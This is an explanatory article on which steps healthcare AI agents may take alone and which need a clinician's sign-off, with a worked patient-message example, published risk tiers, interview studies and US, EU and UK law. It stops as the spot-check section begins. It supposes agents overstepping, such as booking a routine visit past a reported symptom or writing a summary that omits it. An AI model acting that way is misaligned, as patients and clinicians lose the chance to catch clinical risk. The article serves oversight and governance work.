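# When AI agents in healthcare may act without a clinician's approval, and when they must pause

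## The steps an AI agent takes in a clinic and how to sort them

An AI agent in healthcare is software that carries out several steps towards a goal and changes things in other systems, for example by booking a slot in the clinic's calendar, writing to the patient record or sending a message. Agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to interpret and produce language by training on huge amounts of text. Clinics now use agents to book appointments, sort patients' messages and prepare orders for tests and medicines. A test programme in Utah goes further by having AI renew prescriptions with less review by physicians.

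Each of these jobs consists of smaller steps, and someone has to decide which of them the agent may take alone. A workable rule has three parts. The agent takes administrative steps on its own, meaning those a person could do correctly from written rules without judging the patient's condition, and employees check a sample afterwards. It pauses when something about the particular case is uncertain. It always stops for a licensed professional when a step requires medical judgement, meaning a decision that depends on assessing a patient's condition, risk or treatment. Applying the rule is harder than stating it, because one patient message can involve all three.

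### What an agent does that a chatbot or a risk score does not

A risk score takes data about a patient and returns a number, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. A chatbot returns text. Neither affects the patient until a person reads the output and acts on it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026), a proposal for kidney medicine, distinguishes agents from both on the same basis. It describes predictive models as giving an estimate at one moment without starting any action, and chatbots as writing fluently but having no lasting goals or authority to act. An agent keeps track of the patient over time, breaks a clinical goal into tasks, and carries out or proposes those tasks within limits that the institution sets.

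In practice, the difference is that a wrong risk score sits on a screen, while a wrong booking is already in the calendar and the patient has already received a text message about it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that agents that select tests and run work in sequence increase the need for limited permissions, an audit trail, ways to recover from errors, and escalation, which means passing a case from the agent to a person with authority to decide it.

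People in the field disagree on what "agent" means. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it works in several steps where earlier results shape later ones, it calls on outside tools or databases, it keeps a memory of the task, or it coordinates several roles. By this definition, a program that searches a database twice and then writes a summary is an agent, even though it changes nothing. *From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025), a viewpoint from rheumatology (the medicine of joints and inflammatory disease), uses "AI agent" for a system with one language model at its centre and "agentic AI" for a system with more than one agent. In interviews with people who build and use these systems for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari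 and colleagues, 2026), a professor of medicine called "agentic" "kind of a buzzword". Another participant would not apply the term to most healthcare products, because most do only one task.

So a clinic can learn very little from the label on a product. It learns more by asking the supplier what the software can change without a person pressing a button, since approval is only an issue where something changes. The definition at the top therefore requires an agent to change things in other systems, which makes it narrower than the survey's.

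### Clinicians, staff and three forms of control

A clinician is a licensed professional, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, acting within what the licence allows. Staff are employees, such as schedulers and receptionists, who have no authority to make medical decisions. The distinction depends on authority and has little to do with skill. A receptionist with twenty years' experience may notice at once that a caller sounds ill, but her job is then to fetch a nurse.

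These people can control an agent in three ways. The first is to approve an action before it takes effect. The strict form of approval is the mandatory stop, where a given type of step never takes effect until a clinician approves it, however confident the agent is. For tests, referrals and prescriptions, the agent usually prepares a draft order in the record, and the order has no effect until a clinician signs it.

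People can also do spot checks, in which they review a sample of the actions the agent has already taken. In a pause, the agent holds an action because something about the case is uncertain, and hands it to a person. A clinic decides in advance which types of step need approval or spot checks, but a pause depends on the case, so the agent may complete one booking request and pause on another that looks the same. The clinic still has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a pause, which is a separate problem of setting confidence thresholds.

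Each of the three has drawbacks. Approval takes a clinician's time on every case, and it protects the patient only if the clinician reads what is on the screen and resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Spot checks take little time, but they find an error only after it has happened, and only if it falls in the sample. They suit errors that can wait a few days to be found.

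Someone also has to be responsible for each action. Xu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a separation between recommending, authorising and executing. The clinician who approves a diagnosis or treatment is responsible for it, as is whoever signs a note. In administrative work, responsibility stays with the operational lead who configures, supervises and approves what the agent does. This matters when work is only spot-checked. If an agent books four hundred visits a week and no named person is responsible for each booking, a named manager still needs to be responsible for the agent.

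### A message about tablets, a check-up and the stairs

Take a patient who writes to her clinic through its online portal:

"Please renew my blood pressure tablets and book my yearly check. I get short of breath on the stairs lately."

An agent that handles this message would take roughly these steps. It confirms who is writing, then chooses a type of visit and a slot. It triages the patient, which means assigning an urgency level that determines how soon a clinician must see them. It prepares the renewal and a blood test, because several common blood pressure drugs can affect the kidneys and blood potassium. It sends a reminder before the visit.

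Most of this is dull, and a clinic gets hundreds of such messages. A receptionist could do the booking in two minutes, but she could not decide whether the stairs matter.

### The sorting test

Four questions, asked in this order, sort each step:

1. Does the step need medical judgement?
2. How bad is the worst likely error?
3. Can someone undo the error, and will anyone notice it in time?
4. Does the agent have the data it needs?

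A step that needs medical judgement is a mandatory stop, and the remaining questions only help decide how fast a clinician has to look at it. A step is administrative if a careful receptionist would get it right using only the clinic's written rules. If she would have to ask a nurse at any point, the step needs medical judgement, even if the nurse's answer is nearly always the same.

Judgement comes before harm in this sorting because nobody can estimate the harm of a clinical step without knowing the patient. Renewing blood pressure tablets is harmless for most people who ask, but it takes medical judgement to find out whether a particular patient is one of them. With an administrative step, a manager can estimate the harm from the step alone. A test based purely on harm would deal more sensibly with clinical steps that are almost harmless, such as renewing a moisturiser, and with harmful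 administrative ones, such as cancelling the wrong person's scan. However, it would require the medical judgement it was supposed to make unnecessary. The drawback of putting judgement first is that clinicians will sign many things that turn out to be trivial.

For the remaining steps, the harm question is about the worst error that is reasonably likely, rather than the worst imaginable, because any booking can end in disaster with enough bad luck. Xu and colleagues use a similar standard when they assign risk by "the highest plausible harm in the intended workflow". Administrative errors can be serious by this standard. If the agent attaches a patient's message to the wrong record, a stranger may read about the patient's illness, and their request is lost.

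Whether a mistake can be undone and whether anyone will notice it are separate questions, and clinics tend to consider only the first. An appointment booked three months too late is easy to move, but only if somebody sees that it is too late. The professor of medicine interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues applied the same thought to whole departments, saying that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. The breathless patient is in primary care, but follow-up there corrects a mistake only if it comes soon enough, and the urgency level determines how soon it comes.

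The data question identifies cases where the agent lacks relevant information. Thongprayoon and colleagues point out that kidney patients' treatment often depends on events from months earlier, spread over many visits, while a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the software that fetches the history misses the relevant entry, the model may overlook a reason not to give a drug. Other facts were never in the record, such as blood pressure readings a patient keeps in a notebook at home.

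An AI agent can take an administrative step with only spot checks if it has the data it needs and a likely error is either mild or one that someone can notice and correct in time. If the data are missing or contradictory, the agent pauses. If a likely error is serious and either nobody would notice it or nobody could reverse it, a member of staff should approve the step first. They need not be a clinician, because the step needs no medical judgement. Alternatively, the clinic can narrow the written rule so that the agent acts only in unmistakable cases and pauses in all others.

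The table shows the test applied to the patient's message, once without her sentence about the stairs and once as she wrote it.

| Step | Medical judgement? | Worst likely error | Undone, and noticed in time? | Data the agent needs | Control without the stairs sentence | Control with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | No | Agent opens or changes another patient's record | Staff can correct an entry; nobody can take back a disclosure | Portal login, name, date of birth | Runs on an exact match, otherwise pauses | Same |
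| Choose visit type | No for a yearly check; yes for a new symptom | Wrong length or wrong kind of visit | Usually noticed at the visit | Booking rules, date of last check | Runs, with spot checks | Waits for the urgency level |
| Choose slot | No, once the time limit is known | Visit comes too late | Easy to move, but the delay is easy to miss | Calendar, time limit, patient's preferences | Runs, with spot checks | Waits for the urgency level |
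| Assign urgency level | Yes | A seriously ill patient waits for weeks | Lost time does not come back, and the clinic may never hear of it | History, medicines, answers to further questions | Does not arise: a written rule sets the yearly interval | Mandatory stop |
| Prepare blood test | Yes | Wrong test, or a needed one missing | Yes, until a clinician signs | Medicines, earlier results | Draft order, mandatory stop | Same; the clinician may want other tests |
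| Prepare renewal | Yes | Patient keeps taking a drug that no longer suits her | Yes, until a clinician signs | Medicines, blood pressure readings, kidney results | Draft order, mandatory stop | Same, with the symptom next to the draft |
| Send reminder | No | Wrong date, or a private detail to a wrong number | A second message corrects a date but not a disclosure | Contact details, confirmed visit | Runs, with spot checks | Runs once the visit is settled |

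Because the message mentions breathlessness on the stairs, the booking depends on a clinical decision, though the agent can still confirm identity and prepare the two drafts for the clinician to sign. Without that sentence, the agent could also complete the booking. Breathlessness on exertion has many causes, including lack of fitness, anaemia and heart failure. Some blood pressure drugs can cause it in people with asthma, so the sentence matters for the renewal too. The word "lately" is clinically relevant because it suggests that the problem is new.

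The agent could hold a provisional slot for the yearly check without telling the patient. If it booked the check and sent her a friendly confirmation for a date in six weeks, the clinician could still move the appointment, but she could easily take the confirmation as the clinic's answer to the symptom she mentioned.

An agent can follow a written rule that sends every message mentioning a symptom to a clinician without using medical judgement, because the rule only ever moves a patient towards a clinician. The weak point is that the agent still has to recognise the symptom. "Short of breath" is easy to recognise, but a patient may describe the same thing by writing that the stairs seem to have got steeper, and a keyword list would let her go straight through to the booking.

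### Published schemes that sort by risk

Xu and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme. They reviewed 223 studies from a search that ended in October 2025 and sorted the uses of agents into four tiers by how severe and how direct the harm would be if the agent were wrong. R0 covers administrative and operational work, where errors cause problems with workflow, compliance, privacy or logistics but little direct danger to patients. R1 covers information for patients, which may mislead them without driving a clinical decision. R2 covers clinical decision support, where an error may influence diagnosis, triage or treatment planning even when a clinician signs off. R3 covers direct interventions and time-critical actions, where an error may cause immediate harm.

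They pair these tiers with a scale of autonomy. An A0 agent only makes suggestions. An A1 agent writes drafts that a person must approve before use. An A2 agent can act, but only with narrow access rights, rule-based checks before each action, and explicit human authorisation for anything high-risk. An A3 agent completes whole tasks without step-by-step approval, under live monitoring and with an immediate stop mechanism.

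Most steps in the example fit the scheme. Booking is R0 and triage is R2 by name. The draft renewal is also R2, and an agent that issued the prescription itself would arguably belong in R3. However, the scheme's table of minimum controls lists A2 only for tiers R1 to R3 and A3 only for R2 and R3, so it has no controls for an agent that acts on administrative work (R0). Elsewhere, the same survey rates hospital automation as R0 and puts its typical autonomy at A2. The omission looks like a drafting error, but it affects the kind of agent a clinic is likely to try first.

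The tiers are also a proposal that nobody has tested as a safety measure. Xu and colleagues call them an operational synthesis. They found no A3 systems in use in the work they reviewed, but this is little evidence about whether such systems would be safe, because hardly any of the research had reached a clinic. They counted 103 studies on benchmarks, 38 in simulation and 30 on old patient data, but only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies.

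Thongprayoon and colleagues, the kidney specialists, sort individual tasks instead of whole applications. Under their proposal, an agent may on its own monitor laboratory values, spot missing tests, organize a patient's data, draft documentation and prompt people about next steps. A clinician must confirm tasks with moderate clinical implications, such as proposing a medication change, recommending a referral to a kidney specialist or suggesting a test. Only clinicians make decisions that directly affect diagnosis or treatment, for example starting or stopping drugs that suppress the immune system. The researchers also want fixed prohibitions in ordinary code that the language model cannot override, such as a ban on ordering drugs that damage the kidneys when the patient's filtration rate (a standard measure of kidney function) is below 30.

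A fixed prohibition is a useful addition to any sorting scheme because it can block a dangerous renewal before the draft reaches a clinician. It cannot be used to approve a renewal, though, because one that breaks no rule may still be wrong for a patient who has started to get breathless.

Madrid-García and colleagues also ask clinics to specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need human review, such as changes to a treatment plan and medication orders. They would hand over more at the start than the kidney specialists would. For a first pilot, they suggest having the agent either summarize patients' histories or sort patient portal messages. When sorting messages, the agent would pass urgent ones to people and handle routine ones, such as appointment confirmations and refill notices, by itself. As of July 2025, they knew of no published study of a fully autonomous agent at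 work in rheumatology. Two of the three authors declare ties to industry, one as an employee of the drug company Roche and one as a part-time adviser to a medical AI firm, so they have some interest in adoption.

### What health professionals say they would hand over

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, held between November 2025 and February 2026. Both groups generally thought it feasible to delegate scheduling, documentation and coordination, but had greater concerns about activities involving uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. One physician wanted clear boundaries around "what must always stay human".

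They were less sure that delegation would save work. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse, who expected to spend her time watching the system instead of doing the task. The researchers use the term second-order workload for the checking, correcting and stepping in that an agent creates. Another nurse would welcome automatic coordination but wanted to know afterwards what the agent had done and what it had changed. A clinic that plans spot checks therefore needs a log that staff can read and time each week for someone to read it.

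Both groups also expected to stay responsible for whatever the agent did. Physicians said they would have to answer for bad outcomes, and nurses said they would be the ones to step in when something looked wrong.

Few of the participants' accounts of agents came from working with one, so these interviews mostly record expectations. The participants were volunteers, and the interviewer briefly explained agentic AI to each of them before asking questions. A sample of 25 people is too small to estimate what share of German nurses would accept an agent that books visits. The study does suggest that the distinction between administrative work and judgement makes sense to people who do both.

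Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, mostly researchers, developers and executives. The study, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, labels only two of them "clinical end user", a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Participants saw agents succeeding in documentation and in administrative work such as billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (the insurer's consent before a treatment). They also saw a place for clinical decision support as long as a person approves the result. One described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, with the clinician still reviewing every change. Participants considered autonomous diagnosis, complex clinical reasoning and real-time intervention in acute care out of reach.

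One participant's example shows that a step that seems administrative can also involve clinicians. Ordering a wheelchair requires nurses, doctors and administrators to pass forms to one another, so an agent that fills in the forms has done only the easy part.

In the same study, the head of a healthcare AI start-up warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into the permanent record "without any human oversight", it would, over enough patients, make "terrible mistakes" that severely affect lives. Nearly everyone else treats documentation as safe. He gave no figures, but he sells this kind of technology, and the warning is unlikely to help his sales.

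The agent might file a one-line note on the patient's message: "Requests renewal and yearly check." The note is accurate but leaves out the stairs. The physician who signs the renewal and the nurse who prepares the visit both read the note instead of the message, and each later reader has less reason to check the original. Another participant made the same point about medicines, where a missing milligram amount is immediately dangerous. By the sorting test, the note fails on noticing because nobody knows that it needs correcting, even though the correction would take seconds. A simple remedy is to show the patient's own words next to the summary.

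### Where the schemes disagree

All of these sources would let an agent do at least some routine work and would leave treatment decisions to clinicians. They disagree about the steps in between, including the example message.

| Step | Sorting test | Xu and colleagues | Thongprayoon and colleagues | Madrid-García and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how urgent a message is | Mandatory stop | R2, clinical decision support | In none of the three risk groups | Agent may do it in a first pilot |
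| Write a note or summary | Runs only as a draft, with the source text beside it | R1 to R2, with clinician sign-off | Low risk while it is a draft | Agent prepares, clinician reviews |
| Order or change a medicine | Mandatory stop | R2 or R3, with human authorisation | Clinician confirms or decides | Human approval |

The papers disagree most sharply about judging urgency. Madrid-García and colleagues list the sorting of portal messages among "purely administrative or preparatory tasks", while Xu and colleagues classify triage as clinical decision support. Thongprayoon and colleagues include inbox triage among the things an agent may do within its authorisation, but do not say which level of approval it needs. In the rheumatology proposal, the agent only picks out urgent messages for people to read, but in doing so it also decides which messages are not urgent, and no clinician reads those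 promptly. If the breathless patient's request lands in the routine pile, it looks like a refill and a booking, which the agent then handles alone.

By contrast, an agent that could only move messages up the queue would not make anyone wait longer, as long as a clinician still read all of them the same day.

The kidney specialists and the start-up head disagree less about documentation than they seem to. The specialists count it as low risk, but they mean drafts, while the start-up head was warning about text that enters the permanent record unread. Most of the disagreement goes away once a clinic asks whether a note takes effect before a person has seen it.

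Whether a clinic sorts whole areas of application or single steps matters more. Xu and colleagues give each area of application a tier based on the highest plausible harm in the workflow. Rating the whole portal this way makes everything in it R2, so a clinician has to approve even reminders. If a clinic instead classes the portal as hospital automation, everything becomes R0, and the message about the stairs goes unread. Sorting by step, as the kidney specialists do, avoids both problems, but it takes more work to set up, and someone has to redo it whenever the agent gains a new ability.

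Madrid-García and colleagues would gradually reduce direct supervision as an agent proves reliable, and would consider diagnostic support and treatment planning only after substantial experience. They do not give a number of cases or an error rate at which supervision should fall. Thongprayoon and colleagues likewise let the thresholds for approval vary with the maturity of the system. A mandatory stop, by contrast, depends on the type of step, so it stays in place despite a good record until someone with the authority to do so takes the step off the list. There is a fair case for reducing supervision of a reliable agent, because if clinicians have signed ten thousand renewals without changing one, their time would probably do more good elsewhere. But the clinicians may also have stopped reading the renewals, and a good record on history summaries is little evidence of how the agent would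 handle treatment.

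## What the law says about administrative and clinical steps

A clinic that sorts an agent's steps into administrative and clinical ones must comply with two bodies of law. Medical device law regulates software as a product, mainly according to what its maker intends it to do. Licensing and medicines law determines who may diagnose, treat and prescribe. Legislators wrote most of these laws before AI agents existed. Newer AI statutes address the distinction between administrative steps and medical judgement more directly, but each covers only part of healthcare.

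### Appointment schedules in American device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which include software for diagnosis or treatment. Congress excluded administrative software in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a software function is not a device if its purpose is "administrative support of a health care facility". FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the statute's examples, which include appointment schedules, billing, admissions, inventory and checks on whether a patient qualifies for health benefits.

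The exclusion applies separately to each function of a product. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software makers, directs them back to the first question for each additional function. An agent that books visits and assigns urgency levels therefore gets a separate answer for each function, as it does under the sorting test. The 2019 guidance divides laboratory software the same way. Storing and displaying results is not a device function, but analysing data from a medical device to flag a value as out of range is.

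Finding a free slot for the patient who wants her yearly check is appointment scheduling. If the agent picks an earlier slot because of what she wrote about the stairs, the maker would have trouble calling that administrative support, even though the visible result is still only a booking.

The FDA can bring an administrative function back under device regulation if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and other statutory conditions are met. Otherwise, it does not review a booking agent before a clinic buys it. The exclusion does not require the clinic to check the bookings afterwards, so spot checks are good practice but not required by device rules.

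### Advice, decisions and urgency

A separate exclusion covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (guidance dated 29 January 2026) explains the four conditions it must meet to stay outside device law. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or single test results. It must support or give recommendations to a health care professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software.

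An agent that makes and carries out a treatment decision alone cannot meet the last two conditions. The FDA does not count software as giving recommendations if it is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement, and software that advises patients does not qualify. In *The Clinician's Veto*, a paper on AI prescribing, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) also interpret the guidance as bringing autonomous agents under FDA regulation.

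Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. It does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it oversees the same program as a device if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. It also treats an algorithm as a device if it uses a radiologist's findings and other patient data to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre.

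Software that drafts orders can more easily fall outside device law. The FDA's examples of software outside that law include sets of standard orders from which a clinician chooses, reminders that a diabetic patient is due a blood test, and warnings about low potassium when a clinician prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A draft that names a single treatment is harder to classify because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as a directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A renewal for a patient who feels well may qualify for this exception. If she reports breathlessness, a clinician might reasonably continue, change or stop the drug, so a draft that offers only the renewal is less likely to qualify.

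Software that assigns routine urgency levels is harder to classify. The FDA lists lower-risk software on which it does not intend to enforce device rules, including symptom questionnaires that recommend the right type of health care facility and checklists that advise a user when to consult a professional. A portal agent that asks about breathlessness and then recommends either the clinic or the emergency department closely resembles these. But software that detects a possible stroke or sepsis in a patient's record and alerts a clinician is a device under full oversight. A patient who takes advice directly from software may therefore have less regulatory protection than one whose clinician receives an alert. An agent that decides a message can wait until next week doesn't quite fit either category.

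The law also does not require an AI agent to pause for a clinician's approval just because it is a medical device. The FDA assesses a product for its intended use, which can include acting alone. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. LaRocco and colleagues report that the agency has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The guidance on decision support is also non-binding, so a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

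The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, the technology on which agents run. It issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, which The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as neither draft guidance nor policy. The approach would rate risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by what the software does and how independently, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026). Xu and colleagues similarly pair tiers of harm with a scale of autonomy. The FDA also suggests assessing software somewhat as hospitals assess a physician's competence. Such a system would almost certainly need new legislation, according to Mondaq's analysis.

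The agency has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Congress may also change what the FDA regulates. A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would specify which AI products belong to the FDA and which to the federal office for health information technology. Comments on the draft are due by 1 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

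### Who may sign an order

Device law does not determine who may prescribe. Section 503(b) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug" before a pharmacy dispenses a prescription medicine, and the states grant the licences. The same section allows refills that the prescriber authorised in the original prescription. If the patient with the blood pressure tablets has refills left, an agent could pass her request to the pharmacy under a written rule, because the request needs no new prescribing decision. If she has none left, a practitioner has to decide whether to renew the prescription. In both cases, her sentence about the stairs still has to reach a clinician.

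Blood tests have a similar requirement. Federal laboratory rules require a request from someone authorised under state law to order tests, so an agent's draft order has no force until such a person adopts it.

A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would let AI prescribe drugs by counting it as a practitioner under section 503(b). This would apply only to AI that the state has authorised to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026. The bill is still a proposal, so it gives AI agents no authority today.

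Few prescribers seem to want AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority, and at most 5% supported it for new prescriptions, even for low-risk drugs. Support reached 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions. The researchers recruited through institutional email lists, so these percentages are a rough guide to opinion in the profession.

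American hospitals may legally start some treatments before a doctor approves them for the particular patient. They can use standing orders, which are written instructions that let a nurse, for example, begin a set treatment for any patient who meets stated criteria. Federal rules for hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, permit these orders under 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3). The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve each order and review it regularly, and the hospital must show that it follows nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign the order promptly in the record. Another rule exempts flu and pneumococcal vaccines from the need for a signed individual order if the hospital has a physician-approved policy and someone assesses contraindications first.

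Standing orders are the best legal precedent for letting agents do more, because they show that the law does not always require prior approval for each patient, even for drugs, if clinicians have approved the rule in advance. The comparison is limited, though, because a nurse who applies a standing order is a clinician and can see when a patient who meets every criterion seems unsuited to the treatment. The regulation makes no provision for software in her place. It also covers hospitals, whereas state law governs most of what happens in an ordinary doctor's office. An agent could reasonably match patients to a standing order and prepare the paperwork for a nurse, but the precedent gives little support for having it apply the order without one.

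### State laws on therapy and insurance

An Illinois statute comes closest to the three-part rule. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative support, which includes scheduling, reminders, billing and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, but the client must consent in writing if the therapist records or transcribes sessions for this purpose. The therapist remains responsible for both kinds of use. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and it may not produce a treatment plan unless the therapist reviews and approves it.

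Illinois law requires an AI agent to pause for a clinician's approval of a treatment plan, but only in therapy. The Act also forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this could prohibit an agent from scanning incoming messages for signs of despair to alert the therapist sooner. A clinic that wants such an alert should get legal advice before turning it on.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers when they decide whether to cover care. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, whether a patient needs the treatment. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The ban does not mention approvals, so it mainly prevents errors that would keep patients from care. The law does not govern a clinic's own agent, which may still prepare the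 request to the insurer.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 would require a human decision maker for critical clinical decisions and for insurers' reviews. WPXI's *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI* reports that it left committee in May 2026. Delaware's House passed a bill that would bar AI agents from being licensed as nurses, physicians or physician assistants, and from using those titles. The bill was before a Senate committee by January 2026, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026). The state's hospital association supported the bill and expected it to leave room for AI in administrative tasks. Denying an agent a licence would prevent it from being the prescriber, but would leave open how much it may do under a clinician's licence.

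Iowa legislators have instead considered a bill, HSB 766, that would license providers of autonomous AI to diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision (Iowa Public Radio, *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). The bill follows a model text from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute's lobbyist argued that such services could help areas short of care, while a lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained person to remain as a safety check. Utah has gone further by waiving some of its own rules for AI pilots, and it approved three more pilots in October 2026 (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

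### Emergency triage and human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in point 5(d), but not appointment booking. It is unclear whether the wording covers a system that sorts an ordinary clinic's inbox by urgency, because a message about tablets and a yearly check is not an emergency call, but some of these messages turn out to be emergencies.

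A clinic's triage software can also be high-risk because of medical device law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must normally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. AI in devices that need this assessment is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. This will include many agents that assign urgency levels or propose treatment, even if they never handle an emergency.

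Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. A tool that sorts incoming documents by type might qualify. An agent that assigns urgency levels to patients probably would not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated evaluation of personal aspects, including health, which software would probably have to do to rank patients by urgency. The exemption also does not cover a system that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

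Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each urgency level before it takes effect, so a hospital could in principle comply with live monitoring and a stop button, which is much weaker than requiring the system to stop for approval.

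The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with tighter limits if they use health data. Guidance from European data protection authorities cites access to health services as an example of such an effect. If an agent alone decides that a breathless patient can wait six weeks, that decision could therefore be challenged unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The restriction would still apply if a clinician only clicked through the agent's list, because human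 involvement has to be meaningful.

Under EU medicines law, a prescription is by definition issued by a qualified professional, so prescribing remains a human task. Each member state decides which professions qualify.

### The United Kingdom's reliance on older law

The UK has no general AI statute. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software with a medical purpose is a medical device, but software that only books appointments is not. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these regulations. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

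The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 limit what an agent may do alone. They require a prescription for prescription-only medicines from an "appropriate practitioner", a term that covers doctors, dentists and other professionals with prescribing rights. As in American hospitals, there is an exception for written protocols. Under a patient group direction, registered professionals such as pharmacists and nurses may supply a named medicine without an individual prescription to patients who meet set criteria. An agent may not use one because it is not a registered professional.

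The UK GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, restricts significant decisions that use health data and involve no meaningful human review. Such decisions generally need the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law. This is the closest UK law comes to requiring a clinician for decisions about urgency levels, but a meaningful review by any person would satisfy it.

### Which stops are law

Signing is the only step at which the law nearly everywhere requires an AI agent to stop for a person. A licensed or qualified person must sign a new prescription in the United States, the EU and the UK, except in pilots like Utah's and under protocols that clinicians have approved in advance. Illinois also requires this for treatment plans in therapy, and California requires it when an insurer refuses care on grounds of medical necessity.

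The mandatory stop for urgency levels is mostly good practice rather than a legal requirement. No American federal rule requires a clinician to approve each level, and European law requires oversight or meaningful human involvement but doesn't reserve the decision for a clinician. The pause for uncertain cases has even less legal support. LaRocco and colleagues note that regulatory guidelines do not require an agent to attach a reliable confidence figure to each decision, which a threshold for pausing would need. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) also identifies unclear autonomy thresholds and escalation rules as the governance gap for agents that triage or carry out protocols.

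If a patient is harmed, a judge in a negligence case can ask whether a careful clinic would have let the agent decide alone, even if no statute required the agent to stop.

| Regime | Booking | Urgency level | Draft order | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Not a device function; no approval rule | Device if time-critical or directive; some symptom questionnaires escape enforcement; no approval rule | Outside device law if the clinician chooses and can review the basis | Licensed practitioner must prescribe; hospital standing orders allow the signature to follow |
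| Illinois (therapy only) | AI may do it; therapist stays responsible | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions | Therapist must review and approve treatment plans | No separate rule; licensing law applies |
| California SB 1120 (insurers only) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify the care as medically unnecessary |
| European Union | Not on the high-risk list | Emergency triage is high-risk, with oversight duties from 2 December 2027; GDPR already limits fully automated decisions | Usually a medical device if it proposes treatment; high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | Qualified professional must prescribe; national law decides who qualifies |
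| United Kingdom | Not a medical device | Medical device if it has a medical purpose; data law limits fully automated decisions | Medical device if it proposes treatment | Appropriate practitioner must prescribe, except under a patient group direction |

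## Running scheduling and other administrative steps with staff spot checks

American device law does not require a clinic to check an agent's bookings, so the clinic has to design its own safeguards. It needs software limits that prevent the worst errors, and a routine for staff to catch the rest in time to correct them.

### The steps and their limits

The sorting test leaves six kinds of step that an agent can usually take alone.

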